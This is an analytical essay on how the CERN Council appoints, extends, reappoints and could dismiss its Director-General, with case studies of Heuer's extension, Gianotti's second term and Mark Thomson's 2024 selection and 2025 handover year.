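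Outsiders have only short summaries, which are easy to misread. The summaries for 2014 and 2019 describe Gianotti's appointments as unanimous, whereas the one for 2024 records only that the Council appointed Thomson. This difference more likely reflects a change in drafting style than dissent, because the 2024 summary also omits the word "unanimously" from its entry on the admission of Slovenia, which required unanimity.

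Secrecy has advantages when a decision is about named people. Delegates need to be able to say that a distinguished physicist manages staff badly, or that a candidate's plan would cost more than their government will pay, and few would say so if newspapers might report it. Many plausible candidates already run a laboratory or a large project, and their staff and funders may lose confidence in them if their application becomes public.

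The secret ballot also protects the states. A small country can vote against its neighbour's candidate without a diplomatic quarrel. The winner is not officially told which governments voted no, which makes it harder for the new Director-General to reward friends or punish opponents. This fits well with the Convention's requirement that the Director-General be independent of every government.

Losing candidates have less protection in practice than on paper, because their names tend to get out. Physics World's *CERN hustings* (1997) named four contenders before the decision. In 2019 GARR named the two people who had stood against Gianotti, and in 2024 Physics World published names from its own sources. Publicity did not always do lasting harm, since Robert Aymar, one of the four in 1997, lost to Luciano Maiani but became Director-General in 2004. However, Aymar was already well established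 as head of the ITER fusion project, and a less prominent candidate might suffer more. No one can know how many people would have refused to apply if they had expected a public contest.

Maiani was President of the Council when he stood for the post, which also shows why outside scrutiny matters. The current Rules require a President with a conflict of interest to hand the chair to a Vice-President for that agenda item. They contain no equally specific rule for a sitting Director-General who seeks another term, although the Director-General attends closed sessions and is among those consulted on minutes and press statements. CERN's conflict-of-interest policy binds everyone who takes part in a session, so a candidate would presumably leave the room, but the public summaries do not record whether this happens.

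Without the ballot figures, physicists and taxpayers can't tell whether a Director-General had overwhelming support or won narrowly in the final vote. They also can't tell whether the Council followed its own procedure, or whether the candidate whom scientists on the Search Committee thought strongest lost for political reasons. CERN's staff and users have to work under the Director-General the Council chooses, and the official explanation they get may be a few sentences of praise from the President.

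The Council could release more without revealing what any delegate said. Publishing the rules for the November ballots would do very little harm, because they contain nothing about any candidate. IOM (2023) published questions and answers about its election rules, including how they had worked in the past, before its May 2023 election. CERN could also publish the December totals, though a narrow result might weaken a new Director-General before the term began. The November figures are the most informative but also the most sensitive, since they would show how badly the losing candidates had done. There is a good case for keeping those figures and the discussion confidential for years.

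## Term length, extension, reappointment and dismissal

CERN's Convention does not fix the length of a Director-General's term. Under Article VI, the Council appoints the Director-General "for a defined period", so every appointment must have an end date, but the Council can choose that date and reappoint the same person any number of times. The drafters limited the President of the Council to three consecutive years and could easily have set a limit for the Director-General too.

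The Director-General's five-year term is a custom. CERN's *Director-General*, an official description of the post, gives the term as "usually for five years". Since 1980 the Council has made three exceptions. It extended Herwig Schopper's term to eight years and Rolf Heuer's to seven, and it gave Fabiola Gianotti a second full term.

### Length of service since 1954

| Director-General | In office | Years | Reason for a departure from five years |
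|---|---|---|---|
| Felix Bloch | 1954–1955 | under 1 | returned to Stanford University |
| Cornelis Bakker | 1955–1960 | over 4 | died in office |
| John Adams (acting) | 1960–1961 | about 1 | filled the vacancy |
| Victor Weisskopf | 1961–1965 | over 4 | started partway through a year |
| Bernard Gregory | 1966–1970 | 5 | |
| Willibald Jentschke (Laboratory I) and John Adams (Laboratory II) | 1971–1975 | 5 | |
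| Léon Van Hove (research) and John Adams (executive) | 1976–1980 | 5 | |
| Herwig Schopper | 1981–1988 | 8 | extension |
| Carlo Rubbia | 1989–1993 | 5 | |
| Chris Llewellyn Smith | 1994–1998 | 5 | |
| Luciano Maiani | 1999–2003 | 5 | |
| Robert Aymar | 2004–2008 | 5 | |
| Rolf Heuer | 2009–2015 | 7 | extension |
| Fabiola Gianotti | 2016–2025 | 10 | second full term |
| Mark Thomson | since 2026 | 5 planned | |

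Directors-General's terms followed no regular pattern in CERN's early years. Bloch went back to California after less than a year. His successor, Bakker, died in an air crash in April 1960, and Adams then ran the laboratory until Weisskopf arrived in 1961. Since 1966 every new Director-General has started on 1 January, and seven of the ten completed periods in the table lasted exactly five years.

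Adams is the only acting head on the list. No deputy automatically takes over when a Director-General dies or resigns, so the Council has to name someone to act if it does not fill the post at once. The Council could give the acting head full powers, or limit that person to routine business until a permanent head arrives.

The Council normally meets about every three months, which would be a long time to wait if a Director-General died suddenly. Under the CERN Rules of Procedure, the President or any five Member States can call an extraordinary session at ten days' notice, and the President can waive the notice period if the matter is extremely urgent. The laboratory's internal arrangements for delegating authority presumably apply until the Council meets.

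In the 1970s CERN had two Directors-General at a time. An amendment to the Convention in January 1971 let it set up a second laboratory to build a second, much larger proton synchrotron. Jentschke ran the existing laboratory and Adams the new one. From 1976 Van Hove and Adams divided the work by function, with Van Hove in charge of research and Adams as executive head. CERN's *Herwig Franz Schopper*, an official biography, describes Schopper as the sole Director-General from 1981, and CERN has had only one at a time since.

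### How Schopper and Heuer stayed longer

According to the caption of a CERN photograph, *Réunion DG avec President Conseil prénomination nouveau Directeur Général* (1980), the Council elected Schopper in April 1980, about eight months before he took office. The photograph is from February and its title mentions a "pre-nomination", so the Council may already have been settling on a candidate before the formal vote. Schopper served until December 1988.

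Schopper spent most of his time as Director-General on the Large Electron-Positron Collider (LEP), whose tunnel the LHC now occupies. CERN's *Herwig Franz Schopper (1924-2025)* describes its construction as the culmination of his years in charge. *Leadership required* (Holgate, 2014) reports that the budget was fixed and lower than in earlier years, and Schopper had to close several other facilities to free up resources. Delegates would understandably hesitate to change the head of the laboratory halfway through such a project, but the vote on his extension and the Council's stated reasons for it are harder to establish than in Heuer's case. Even with eight years in office, Schopper left before LEP started up in 1989 under Rubbia.

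Heuer, a German physicist, took office in January 2009. In June 2011 the Council still expected him to leave at the end of 2013. CERN's *Hundred and Fifty-Ninth Session of Council* (2011) records that the Council extended the contract of Stephen Myers, the director for accelerators, to 31 December 2013, the end of Heuer's mandate. By December 2011 the Belgian delegation had apparently raised the question of a longer term. The agenda for that month's session, CERN (2011), lists a letter marked "BE del" under an item on the procedure for choosing a Director-General.

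In March 2012 the Council extended Heuer's term by two years, to 31 December 2015. According to CERN's *Hundred and Sixty-Second Session of Council* (2012), delegates discussed whether "special circumstances in the life of the Organization" justified the "very exceptional consideration" of an extension, and agreed that such circumstances existed.

Belgium had proposed the extension. Its delegate, Walter Van Doninck, told Gillies in *An interview with the DG* that the LHC's first long shutdown "needed management continuity". CERN planned to switch the collider off in 2013 and 2014 and restart it at higher energy at the end of 2014. Without the extension, a new Director-General would have taken over on 1 January 2014, in the middle of the work. The extension moved the handover to a year after the planned restart.

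The Council granted this extension 21 months before Heuer's term was due to end, about when it normally sets up a Search Committee. The extension therefore replaced a search, so nobody else could apply and the delegates had no shortlist to compare Heuer with. CERN announced the discovery of the Higgs boson four months later, so the extension was not a reward for it.

Some states may have had doubts. The record of the March session describes three other decisions as unanimous, including the reappointment of the head of the pension fund, but not the decision on Heuer. This is weak evidence of dissent, because CERN's summaries use "unanimous" inconsistently. It is somewhat stronger than a comparison between years, though, since all four decisions appear in the same document.

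The phrases "special circumstances" and "very exceptional" may come from CERN/2329, because the item appears under that procedure's title. A CERN timetable allotted ten minutes to the revision of Article 2 of the procedure in December 2012, nine months after the extension. The revision may have been related to extensions, but the timing alone does not establish that.

The majority needed for an extension is also unclear. The current Rules do not mention extensions in their table of majorities. The two-thirds majority for appointments ought to apply, because an extension gives someone the post for a period the Council has not yet appointed them to. Otherwise a simple majority could keep a Director-General in office indefinitely by adding a year or two at a time.

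Extending a Director-General's term also affects the rest of the senior team. Heuer told Gillies that his directors had a mandate to the end of 2013 and that any changes would be "evolutionary not revolutionary". CERN recorded that in June 2014 the Council extended the contracts of two directors to the end of 2015, when Heuer would leave. CERN's *Two-Hundred-and-Twenty-Third Session of the Council* (2025) records the appointment of Thomson's department heads for 2026–2030, the same five years as his own term. If the Council ever extends that term, it will also have to decide what to do about the terms of the heads of thirteen departments.

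### Gianotti's second term

Gianotti's first term ran until the end of 2020. According to CERN, the Council opened a full search on 14 March 2019 with a new Search Committee, and Gianotti had to compete to keep her post. The Council could instead have extended her term, as it had extended Heuer's, or asked her to stay without a search.

Her rivals were Holtkamp and Nakada. Holtkamp, a German accelerator physicist at the SLAC laboratory in California, had been a senior manager at the ITER fusion project. Nakada had been the first leader of LHCb, one of the four large LHC experiments. Holtkamp came from outside CERN, so the delegates had a real alternative to continuity.

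The Council selected Gianotti on 6 November 2019. CERN's *Hundred and Ninety-Sixth Session of the Council* (2019) records that on 12 December the Council unanimously appointed her for five years from 1 January 2021. At the same session, it gave second terms to its President, one of its Vice-Presidents and three members of the Scientific Policy Committee. The Director-General's post had thus been the exception at CERN, where second terms were normal for other offices.

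CERN announced that Gianotti's reappointment was the first time it had appointed a Director-General for "a full second term". Schopper and Heuer had both served well beyond five years, but through extensions. Adams had held the title of Director-General for ten consecutive years, from 1971 to 1980, though in two different posts and always alongside a colleague. *Gianotti elected to second term as CERN director-general* (Feder, 2019) describes Gianotti as the first person elected to a second term, which is true only if Adams's two posts count as separate jobs. Gianotti was the first to win a second full term in the same post, and nobody else has run the whole laboratory alone for ten years.

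The main reason for keeping Gianotti was continuity. Ursula Bassler, the President of the Council, mentioned three projects that would benefit from her leadership and experience: the LHC upgrade, the new European Strategy, and the Science Gateway, a public education centre that CERN was about to build. Bassler also praised Gianotti's first term and called her a role model, especially for women in science.

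Physics World's *Fabiola Gianotti to remain CERN boss until 2025* made a similar case, calling continuity at the top "vital". The LHC was in its second long shutdown and would then run for three years before another shutdown, from 2024 to 2026, when CERN would install the upgrade. The article also noted that the upgraded machine would not be running when Gianotti left. A second term could therefore delay a change of leadership during the upgrade but not prevent it.

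At the session that appointed Gianotti, the Council heard that the next long shutdown would begin in January 2025 instead of 2024. CERN was still preparing for it in September 2025, three months before the end of her second term, so her successor will have to oversee the installation that Physics World had expected her to manage. Heuer's extension was easier to justify on these grounds, because it covered a specific shutdown less than a year away and lasted only as long as the Council thought necessary.

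The next collider was a better reason for a full term. In November 2019 European physicists expected to finish updating their strategy the following May, and the next Director-General would have to turn it into a project that governments might pay for. Gianotti knew the designs and had spent four years dealing with the governments. But a new strategy is arguably also a good time to appoint a new head. Someone who took over in January 2021 would have had five years to carry it out and no earlier position to defend.

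Leaders below the Director-General can also provide continuity. When Maiani replaced Llewellyn Smith in January 1999, CERN was building the LHC, a far larger job than the later upgrade. CERN announced then that Lyn Evans would stay on as project leader for another three years. Changing the Director-General while keeping the project leader was a realistic alternative in 2019, and the public explanations for Gianotti's reappointment don't include a reason why it would not have been enough.

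Press coverage of the reappointment was friendly. Evans told Physics World that Gianotti had been "very good" at managing the laboratory, and Nigel Lockyer, then director of Fermilab, the main particle physics laboratory in the United States, congratulated her on a "historic second term". Neither Physics World nor Feder quoted anyone who opposed the reappointment. But Evans and Lockyer both worked closely with CERN, and few physicists who depend on CERN would publicly criticise its Director-General on the day her reappointment was announced.

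Physics World questioned the plan, putting the cost of a tunnel for a 100-kilometre collider at around £5 billion and asking whether CERN would ever build one. It also said the highest-energy machines might move to Japan or China. A physicist who shared those doubts might have preferred a Director-General less attached to the large collider, and would have to wait until 2026 for another chance to get one.

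Unlike an extension, the contest also risked weakening the sitting Director-General. If the Council had chosen Holtkamp or Nakada on 6 November 2019, Gianotti would have stayed in charge for almost fourteen months after everyone learned that it wanted someone else. She would have had to negotiate budgets and supervise the shutdown with much less authority. Delegates who feared this would have had a reason to vote for her even if they slightly preferred a rival. Strong outsiders may also decide not to apply if they expect the sitting Director-General to win.

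### The sitting Director-General as a candidate

Gianotti continued to do her job throughout the search and regularly appeared before the people who would vote on her. In June 2019 she presented CERN's financial and scientific plan for 2020–2024. Four of those years fell in the term she was competing for. CERN recorded that delegates were worried about how little money the plan left for new projects, but they approved it. Bassler, who was also on the Search Committee, then publicly thanked Gianotti and her team for a "robust and coherent" plan and the Member States for their "resounding vote of confidence" in the management.

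These thanks were probably routine, but Holtkamp and Nakada had no comparable opportunity to show delegates a fully costed plan. Gianotti also reported on membership applications to the Closed Council in June and on 26 September, less than six weeks before the selection, according to CERN's *Hundred and Ninety-Third Session of the Council* (2019) and the CERN record for September.

Some of this advantage is legitimate. Delegates had watched Gianotti run the laboratory for more than three years, and an employer should use such evidence. They also knew about her mistakes, whereas an outsider can present a plan that has never been tested against a budget. But a Director-General also has several formal duties in the Council, and some of them are closely connected to the selection itself.

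Under the CERN Council's 2023 Rules of Procedure, the Director-General acts as Secretary of the Council, and in that role checks the delegates' credentials before each session and reports on them to the Council. A Director-General seeking another term would therefore check the credentials of the people voting on it. The Secretary also sends out the notices of meetings and tells the Member States when one of them has lost its vote over unpaid contributions. The 2023 Rules were not in force during Gianotti's contest; the Council adopted an earlier revision in June 2019, while the search was under way.

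The Director-General also belongs to the six-member steering group that helps the President prepare sessions. The other five members are the President, the two Vice-Presidents, and the chairs of the Finance Committee and the Scientific Policy Committee, who all sit on the Search Committee because of their offices. If the steering group had the same composition in 2019, Gianotti was meeting regularly with half of the ten people who were assessing her and her rivals.

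Applications raise a similar problem. They go to the Council Secretariat, and the Director-General is responsible for ensuring that the Council has this office's support. The Secretariat's staff may keep applications strictly confidential, but an outside candidate could reasonably wonder who might see them.

The Director-General must attend all Council meetings, with no exception for a meeting that compares candidates for the post. A Director-General who is a candidate could still leave the room for that item, but would remain Secretary of the Council. The public records from 2019 do not show whether anyone else took over Gianotti's duties as Secretary for matters connected with the search. The Council could avoid most of this conflict of interest by giving those duties to its Legal Counsel whenever a sitting Director-General applies.

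National support is a harder problem for a sitting Director-General than for other candidates. After her selection, GARR quoted Gianotti as thanking Italy's research and foreign ministries for "their important support". Unlike her rivals, she was already bound by the Convention's ban on government instructions, though her thanks are no evidence that she broke it. Still, a Director-General deals with governments' contracts, budget requests and favourite projects. One who hopes for another term also needs those governments' votes, and so has more reason to please them than one who cannot be reappointed.

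### "A single fixed period"

The 2024 notice specifies a "single fixed period of five years". The Council may have decided after Gianotti's ten years that nobody should have a second term again, but the wording could also predate her reappointment. Holgate quotes several passages from the 2014 notice, including its opening and the list of duties, but not the term length. The Council approved the text of the 2019 advertisement, but its public record does not reproduce it.

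If the phrase first appeared in 2024, the Council probably wanted to return to single terms. If it was already in the 2014 notice, the Council advertised a single period and then gave Gianotti two, so the phrase would do little to prevent another second term. It might also mean only that the Council was filling the post for one period at a time.

The most natural reading is that "single" rules out reappointment and "fixed" rules out an extension. But an advertisement cannot limit the powers that the Convention gives the Council. The delegates could reappoint Thomson by the usual vote of two-thirds of all Member States. If CERN/2329 contains a rule against reappointment, they could amend that rule first, apparently by a simple majority, since the Convention does not require a larger one for changes to the procedure. Only an amendment to the Convention could bind a later Council.

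The notice still matters politically. In 2024 some people may have decided not to apply because they expected an open contest for the term that starts in 2031. Others may have given up good jobs to compete for a post that they understood to last five years. If the Council kept Thomson on beyond five years, both groups could fairly complain that it had changed the terms afterwards. Thomson has no grounds for expecting a longer term.

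The question of whether to keep the Director-General may come up around March 2029, when the Council would normally open the next search. The Council is scheduled to decide on the new collider in June 2028. If it approves the collider, CERN will be starting its largest project since the LHC when delegates decide whether to look for a new head, and they will be able to make the same case for continuity that they made for Heuer and Gianotti. If the collider decision is late, the case may seem even stronger, because a change of Director-General could then interrupt the negotiations over money.

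### Dismissal

The Convention allows the Council to dismiss a Director-General "by the same majority" it needs to appoint one. It lists no grounds, so the Council does not have to prove misconduct, incapacity or poor performance, and could dismiss a Director-General because it wanted a different policy. The Convention also does not require notice, a hearing or an appeal. A Director-General's letter of appointment may contain terms on notice and compensation, but those would affect the cost of a dismissal more than the Council's power to dismiss.

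Other senior staff have more formal protection than the Director-General. Under a version of the Staff Rules that CERN circulated in 2011, the Director-General must consult a three-person board chosen by the President before a staff member appointed by the Council can be dismissed for unsatisfactory service. The board must hear both the Director-General and the staff member, and then gives its opinion to the President. This process covers directors, but the Convention does not require the Council to do anything similar before it removes the Director-General.

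The Director-General's main protection is the majority required for dismissal. Nine of the 25 Member States can block a dismissal that the other sixteen want, just by abstaining. Any nine can also prevent a reappointment at the end of the term. A Director-General who has lost the confidence of half the Council is therefore fairly safe until the term ends but has almost no chance of another.

The length of the term matters more than the dismissal clause, because governments that are merely disappointed are unlikely to assemble the two-thirds majority needed to dismiss a Director-General. They would have to agree that the problem was serious enough to justify the public embarrassment and another search. A five-year term therefore lets the Director-General take unpopular decisions, such as closing an experiment, without worrying about votes every few months, but it also means that the Council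 may have to keep a mediocre Director-General for years.

The Rules of Procedure also create practical obstacles to dismissal. A state that wants the Council to consider a paper on dismissal has to give the Director-General a month's warning, during which the Director-General could look for nine supportive governments. A paper from the President would avoid this delay, so whether the matter reaches a vote at all could depend on the President's attitude. Five states can demand an extraordinary session, but the notice would go out in the Director-General's name, as Secretary.

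A vote to dismiss the Director-General might not be secret, because the rule on secret ballots for appointments does not mention dismissals. If that rule does not apply, the Council would vote openly unless two Member States asked for a secret ballot. Two almost certainly would, since few governments would want a Director-General who survived the vote to know that they had voted for dismissal.

The Council is not known to have dismissed any Director-General since 1954. Bloch left of his own accord, Bakker died, and the others served out their terms or extensions. The power to dismiss may still have had some influence, since a Director-General who knows that the Council could use it has a reason to settle disagreements early, and a private warning from the President would leave no public trace. The Council can also restrain a Director-General it no longer trusts without dismissing them, by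 sending back a plan, refusing a proposed director, or withdrawing authority that it has delegated beyond the Convention's minimum. If it did dismiss someone, it could name an acting head at the same session to run the laboratory during the search for a successor.

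## The selection of Mark Thomson and the handover year

Mark Thomson is the only Director-General the Council has chosen under the 2023 version of its procedure. His selection is easier to follow than earlier ones because the British government campaigned openly for him and he wrote about the handover during it. Most of the dates below come from CERN's records of the Council's sessions.

| Date | Event |
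|---|---|
| 21–22 March 2024 | The Council opens the procedure and sets up the Search Committee |
| 2 April 2024 | The British government announces its support for Thomson |
| 31 May 2024 | Applications close |
| 6 November 2024 | The Council selects Thomson |
| 12–13 December 2024 | The Council appoints him for 1 January 2026 to 31 December 2030 |
| 28–29 March 2025 | The Council endorses his management structure |
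| 19–20 June 2025 | The Council appoints his five directors |
| 25–26 September 2025 | The Council appoints his 13 department heads |
| 1 January 2026 | Thomson takes office |

### The British campaign

Britain announced its candidate on 2 April, eleven days after the March session ended. Under CERN's vacancy notice, applicants needed only a letter and a CV, but the British government treated the contest as an election between states. Its press release, *UK backing leading physicist Professor Mark Thomson to lead CERN*, included praise from two ministers, Michelle Donelan for science and Lord Ahmad for the Foreign Office. Its campaign brochure, *Professor Mark Thomson* (2024), listed a contact at each of their ministries. The government also published the brochure in French (*Professeur Mark Thomson*, 2024), Spanish (*Profesor catedrático Mark Thomson*, 2024) and German. Spain has a vote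 on the Council, although Spanish is not one of the Council's working languages.

In the brochure, Thomson made promises to scientists, to the Member States and to CERN's staff. He would finish the LHC upgrade on schedule, establish the next big project and make wider use of CERN's existing accelerators. Within six months he would meet representatives of the Member States and then work out how CERN could better serve each country's priorities. He would aim for a better balance of gender and nationality among the staff. He would also write a five-year strategic plan to guide investment.

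The promise to the Member States addressed an existing complaint. According to slides from CERN's site and civil engineering department, Gianotti said on 30 April 2024 that several states with too few of their nationals on the staff had openly warned that their support for the next collider might depend on an improvement. Thomson's promise will be hard to keep for everyone, because one country's share of the jobs or contracts can rise only if another's falls. He had also spent years on the British side of this competition. According to the brochure, he helped write a national strategy for dealing with CERN that aimed, among other things, to win more contracts for British industry.

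Thomson wrote in the brochure that the next Director-General would have to ensure that "national priorities are also the priority of CERN". Most governments would welcome that from a candidate, but it fits awkwardly with the Convention, which requires a Director-General to be independent of all governments, whose priorities often conflict.

The Conservatives lost power in July 2024, and the new Labour government kept Thomson as the UK's candidate. A second brochure, also called *Professor Mark Thomson* (2024), mentioned his experience of funding negotiations and of the energy and inflation crisis. The UK government's *UK celebrates 70 years of science breakthroughs at CERN* used the laboratory's anniversary to promote him and included an endorsement from the head of the Institute of Physics. Another government press release listed Michele Dougherty, head of physics at Imperial College London,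 among his supporters.

Thomson was executive chair of the Science and Technology Facilities Council (STFC), the agency that funds British particle physics, and Dougherty sat on its governing council, which he chaired. She may well have been sincere, but a physicist whose field depends on STFC money has little reason to criticise its head in public. The British endorsements are therefore weaker evidence of his standing than foreign colleagues' comments. Dirk Ryckbosch, a Belgian delegate to the CERN Council, told Physics World after the selection that Thomson was a "perfect match" for CERN.

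Outsiders cannot tell how many votes the campaign won. Delegates could also judge Thomson directly. E2's *Mark Thomson to become next Director-General of CERN in 2026*, an article on a Swiss research policy site, says that Switzerland's delegation heard a presentation he gave as a candidate. His rivals presumably gave one too, in which case small states that received a glossy brochure from only one candidate could still compare all three.

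The Council said little about why it chose Thomson. Its President, Eliezer Rabinovici, referred to Thomson's "outstanding qualities" in CERN's announcement but did not specify them. Gianotti mentioned his "great managerial experience".

### The other candidates and the next collider

CERN did not publish the shortlist. Physics World named Thomson's rivals as Robbert Dijkgraaf, a Dutch theoretical physicist and former science minister, and Paris Sphicas, a Greek particle physicist.

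The biggest decision ahead was whether to build the Future Circular Collider (FCC), of which the FCC-ee would be the first stage. Physics World put its cost at about £12 billion and reported that Germany, CERN's largest contributor, had publicly objected to the price earlier in 2024. Thomson supported the project with conditions. He wrote in the brochure that the FCC was scientifically the best option, and that the main question was whether CERN could afford it. He promised the Council a transparent cost model and a plan for raising money beyond the Member States' normal contributions. He also said delegates should have an alternative plan to consider when they decided.

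Governments that wanted the FCC and governments that feared its cost could both vote for this position. Thomson's research may have made it more convincing, because he had not built his career on the FCC. He had worked on detectors for two proposed linear colliders, the International Linear Collider and CERN's own Compact Linear Collider.

It is unclear what Dijkgraaf and Sphicas would have done about the collider, because neither seems to have published a programme and the Council treats candidates' statements as confidential. Sphicas had a good reason to be discreet, since campaigning for one collider would have undermined the consultation he was helping to run for the update of the European Strategy. He sat on the update's four-person secretariat as chair of the European Committee for Future Accelerators, which represents particle physicists across Europe. According to CERN's record for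 June 2024, the Council set up this secretariat three weeks after applications closed.

The British government therefore made Thomson's views on the collider public, while outsiders knew nothing comparable about the other two candidates. Delegates probably had statements from all three, but CERN's staff and users, who could not vote, could read only Thomson's programme.

Losing to Thomson did Sphicas no visible harm. In March 2025 he reported to the Council on the Strategy's progress, at the session where Thomson presented his plans for CERN's management.

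### A Council delegate as candidate

Thomson applied to lead CERN while he was a member of the Council, which chooses the Director-General. CERN's announcement of his selection described him as Britain's delegate since 2018, and Ryckbosch called him "a current member of the council". He apparently still had his seat when the Council selected him.

He also stayed at STFC. In slides for British particle physicists (STFC, 2024), he assured them that the nomination would have "no impact on the importance I place in my day job". Minutes from STFC (2025) show that he chaired the agency's governing council on 14 May 2024, and STFC's minutes for 10 September and 26 November also list him as chair. For at least twenty days after his selection, then, he was both CERN's next head and the head of a funding agency in its second-largest contributor. He probably stayed at STFC until the end of the year,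 since CERN's official biography, *Mark Thomson*, dates his time there from 2018 to 2024, and Dunning reported in *Imperial professor appointed Executive Chair of major UK science funding body* that Dougherty would succeed him in January 2025.

The public records do not say when Thomson left the British delegation, but he probably left by January 2025. In June 2025 he wrote that he was almost six months into his role as Director-General designate, and the Council's rules bar anyone on CERN's payroll from serving as a delegate. If CERN paid him from the start of that role, he had to give up his seat by then.

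CERN's Rules of Procedure have no specific provision for a delegate who applies for the post. Their only specific conflict-of-interest rule, on handing over the chair, applies only to the President. The confidential procedure, CERN/2329, may cover this case. If it does not, only CERN's general conflict-of-interest policy applied. CERN adopted that policy in 2015 for all "CERN contributors". In a separate CERN document on integrity, the term covers staff, contractors and anyone engaged in any other capacity at CERN or on its behalf. It fits a delegate poorly, because a delegate acts on behalf of a government, but the Rules of Procedure also refer to the policy when they describe how participants in Council sessions should behave.

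CERN's *Guidelines for disclosure of conflict of interest* require people to disclose a conflict as soon as they become aware of it, especially if they have to advise or decide on the matter. Thomson's candidacy was known from 2 April, so whether he withdrew from the Council's business on the appointment matters more than disclosure. The public records don't show whether he did.

His own vote made little difference. Britain had one of the 24 votes and could have sent its other delegate or a substitute, who would also have voted for him.

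Access to information mattered more, because a candidate who received the delegates' confidential papers on his rivals would know what he had to beat. As a delegate, Thomson was also entitled to take part in March 2024, when the Council approved the qualification profile and chose the external members of the Search Committee. The British government named him as its candidate less than two weeks later, so he very likely already knew that he would stand when the Council made these decisions. The Council could easily prevent both problems by requiring delegates who intend to apply to leave their delegation before the search opens.

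Six years on the Council also meant that Thomson knew many of the people who would vote. No rule could remove that advantage, and it would make little sense to try, because the Council had also seen how he negotiated and whether he kept his word. His job at STFC was relevant experience too. Building the FCC depends largely on persuading finance ministries, and he knew how they decide from asking one for money every year. But other governments may suspect him of favouring Britain, which funded STFC and campaigned for his election.

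His rivals had useful connections too. Vice-Presidents Eric Laenen and Costas Fountas, both members of the Search Committee, came from the Dutch and Greek delegations, so Dijkgraaf and Sphicas each had a compatriot on the committee. Dijkgraaf had also served on the 2014 Search Committee. Hugh Montgomery, who sat on the 2024 committee as chair of the Scientific Policy Committee, was one of Sphicas's three colleagues on the Strategy secretariat.

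UKRI's *UK Committee on CERN (UKCC)*, a web page last updated on 20 August 2024, lists Jocelyn Monroe as a member. A physicist of the same name was on the Search Committee. The UK committee also included several STFC staff and the science ministry official whom the brochure gave as a contact for Thomson's campaign. Monroe's entry may have been out of date, since it places her at Royal Holloway and CERN's record places her at Oxford. Nothing suggests that she had any part in the campaign. But if the Council wants outsiders to trust the shortlist, it could publish the interests that Search Committee members declare and say who stood aside from which discussion.

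A working group presented draft recommendations on the rights and obligations of the Council's officers on 11 December 2024, according to the programme in CERN's *Finance Committee* (2024). This was the day before the session that appointed Thomson. The Council approved the final recommendations in June 2025, but their content isn't public. They concern office holders such as the President and committee chairs, so they may not cover an ordinary delegate in Thomson's position.

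### The handover year

Thomson spent 2025 as Director-General designate. CERN's vacancy notice had set the year aside for "consultation and familiarisation", and Thomson used it to build his team. Gianotti kept all the legal powers of the office until 31 December.

Thomson started with the management structure, and CERN's *Two-Hundred-and-Twenty-First Session of the Council* (2025) records that the delegates endorsed his proposal in March, before he had nominated anyone. They could therefore debate which jobs CERN needed without debating who would get them. In *CERN management structure for 2026–2030*, Thomson explained that he had consulted widely and wanted to avoid "changes for the sake of change". He left the accelerator departments alone because he thought that reorganising them could delay the LHC upgrade. But he created a sector for site operations, whose director works much like a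 company's chief operating officer. He also turned the international relations sector into one for stakeholder relations, with more emphasis on the Member States, the two host states and the European Union, whose support the FCC would need.

The Council appointed the directors next, in June. CERN's *Two-Hundred-and-Twenty-Second Session of the Council* (2025) lists five appointments, each from 1 January 2026 to 31 December 2030, the same term as Thomson's. Each appointment required the votes of two-thirds of all Member States, as Thomson's had. The Council only "took note" of his choice of chief information officer, a sixth senior post, so he seems to have filled it without a vote.

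Thomson's *CERN management structure for 2026–2030, part 2* lists among the new directors Oliver Brüning, who led the LHC upgrade project, and Gautier Hamel de Monchenault, who headed the CMS experiment. Ursula Bassler became director for stakeholder relations. She had been President of the Council when it reappointed Gianotti, and would now lobby many of the governments whose delegates she had chaired. The Council appointed her at the same session where it approved the recommendations on its officers' obligations. Few people could know those governments better, but a President who might later want a directorship has a reason to stay on good terms with the management.

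Thomson invited CERN's staff to put themselves forward for the 13 department head posts, partly in response to a 2023 staff survey. He and the new directors agreed on the nominations, and the Council made the appointments in September. Thomson reported in *CERN management structure for 2026–2030, part 3* that the invitation had also helped find people for other posts. He planned to choose the group leaders, one level down, in the same way by the end of October.

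The new team doesn't yet reflect the campaign's emphasis on countries "large or small". According to the Council's records, five of the 19 senior managers below Thomson are Italian, and only one, Kasia Pokorska from Poland, comes from CERN's nine Member States in central and eastern Europe. Most of those states joined late, so they have fewer people with long experience at CERN, and Thomson's promise was about the staff as a whole. Still, these are the most visible jobs he had to fill, and nine states are enough to block an appointment.

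A handover year helps a new head a great deal. Thomson took office with a structure the Council had endorsed and a full set of managers whose terms match his own. He did not have to work with his predecessor's directors, and nobody had to run a department for months without knowing whether they would keep the job. He had also met much of the staff before he had power over them.

The handover year also has drawbacks. Choosing the head and the senior team took up part of six Council sessions over eighteen months. Other organisations lost people to the new team. CMS, for example, had to replace its leader during its own upgrade, and MIT titled its account of the session *Conclusion of June's CERN Council Session has major consequences for CMS*. Matching terms are also awkward when someone's career does not fit the cycle. In March 2024 the Council had to extend the contract of Mike Lamont, the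 accelerator director, past the usual retirement age so that he could serve until Gianotti left.

Meanwhile, the outgoing Director-General was making decisions that her successor would have to carry out. In June 2025 Gianotti presented the financial and scientific plan for 2026–2030, which covers Thomson's whole term, and the Council approved its overall strategy and the draft budget for his first year. In September, according to CERN, the Council also approved the timetable she presented for deciding on the FCC by June 2028. Thomson may have influenced both documents, but he was not formally responsible for either. The damage is limited because management updates the plan every year and the Council noted that the timetable might change.

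If the Council keeps to this calendar, it will choose Thomson's successor in November 2029, when he has nearly a quarter of his five-year term left. A shorter handover would reduce his time as outgoing head but give his successor less time to recruit.

### The first year in office

Thomson inherited the main scientific decision of his first year. The European Strategy Group had submitted its recommendations in December 2025, a few weeks before he took office, and the Council adopted the update in Budapest on 22 May 2026. The Council also asked CERN's management for a funding plan for the FCC-ee, which is very close to what Thomson had promised as a candidate. The European Physical Society's *The CERN Council decided to update the European Strategy for Particle Physics* (2026) adds that the decision due by 2028 will take account of public consultations in France and Switzerland, where CERN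 would dig the tunnel. CERN will therefore need acceptance from the people who live above the tunnel as well as a good cost model.

The other large task is the LHC upgrade. CERN switched the collider off at the end of June 2026 to replace 1.2 kilometres of magnets and other components (Banks, 2026, *CERN says Large Hadron Collider has 'exceeded every expectation'*). The shutdown began on the date given to the Council in September 2024, during the search for a Director-General. According to CERN's record of that session, management and the collaborations had already agreed on a one-year delay because of technical risks in the experiments. The shutdown is now due to last into 2030, the final year of Thomson's term, so another one-year delay would leave the restart to his successor.

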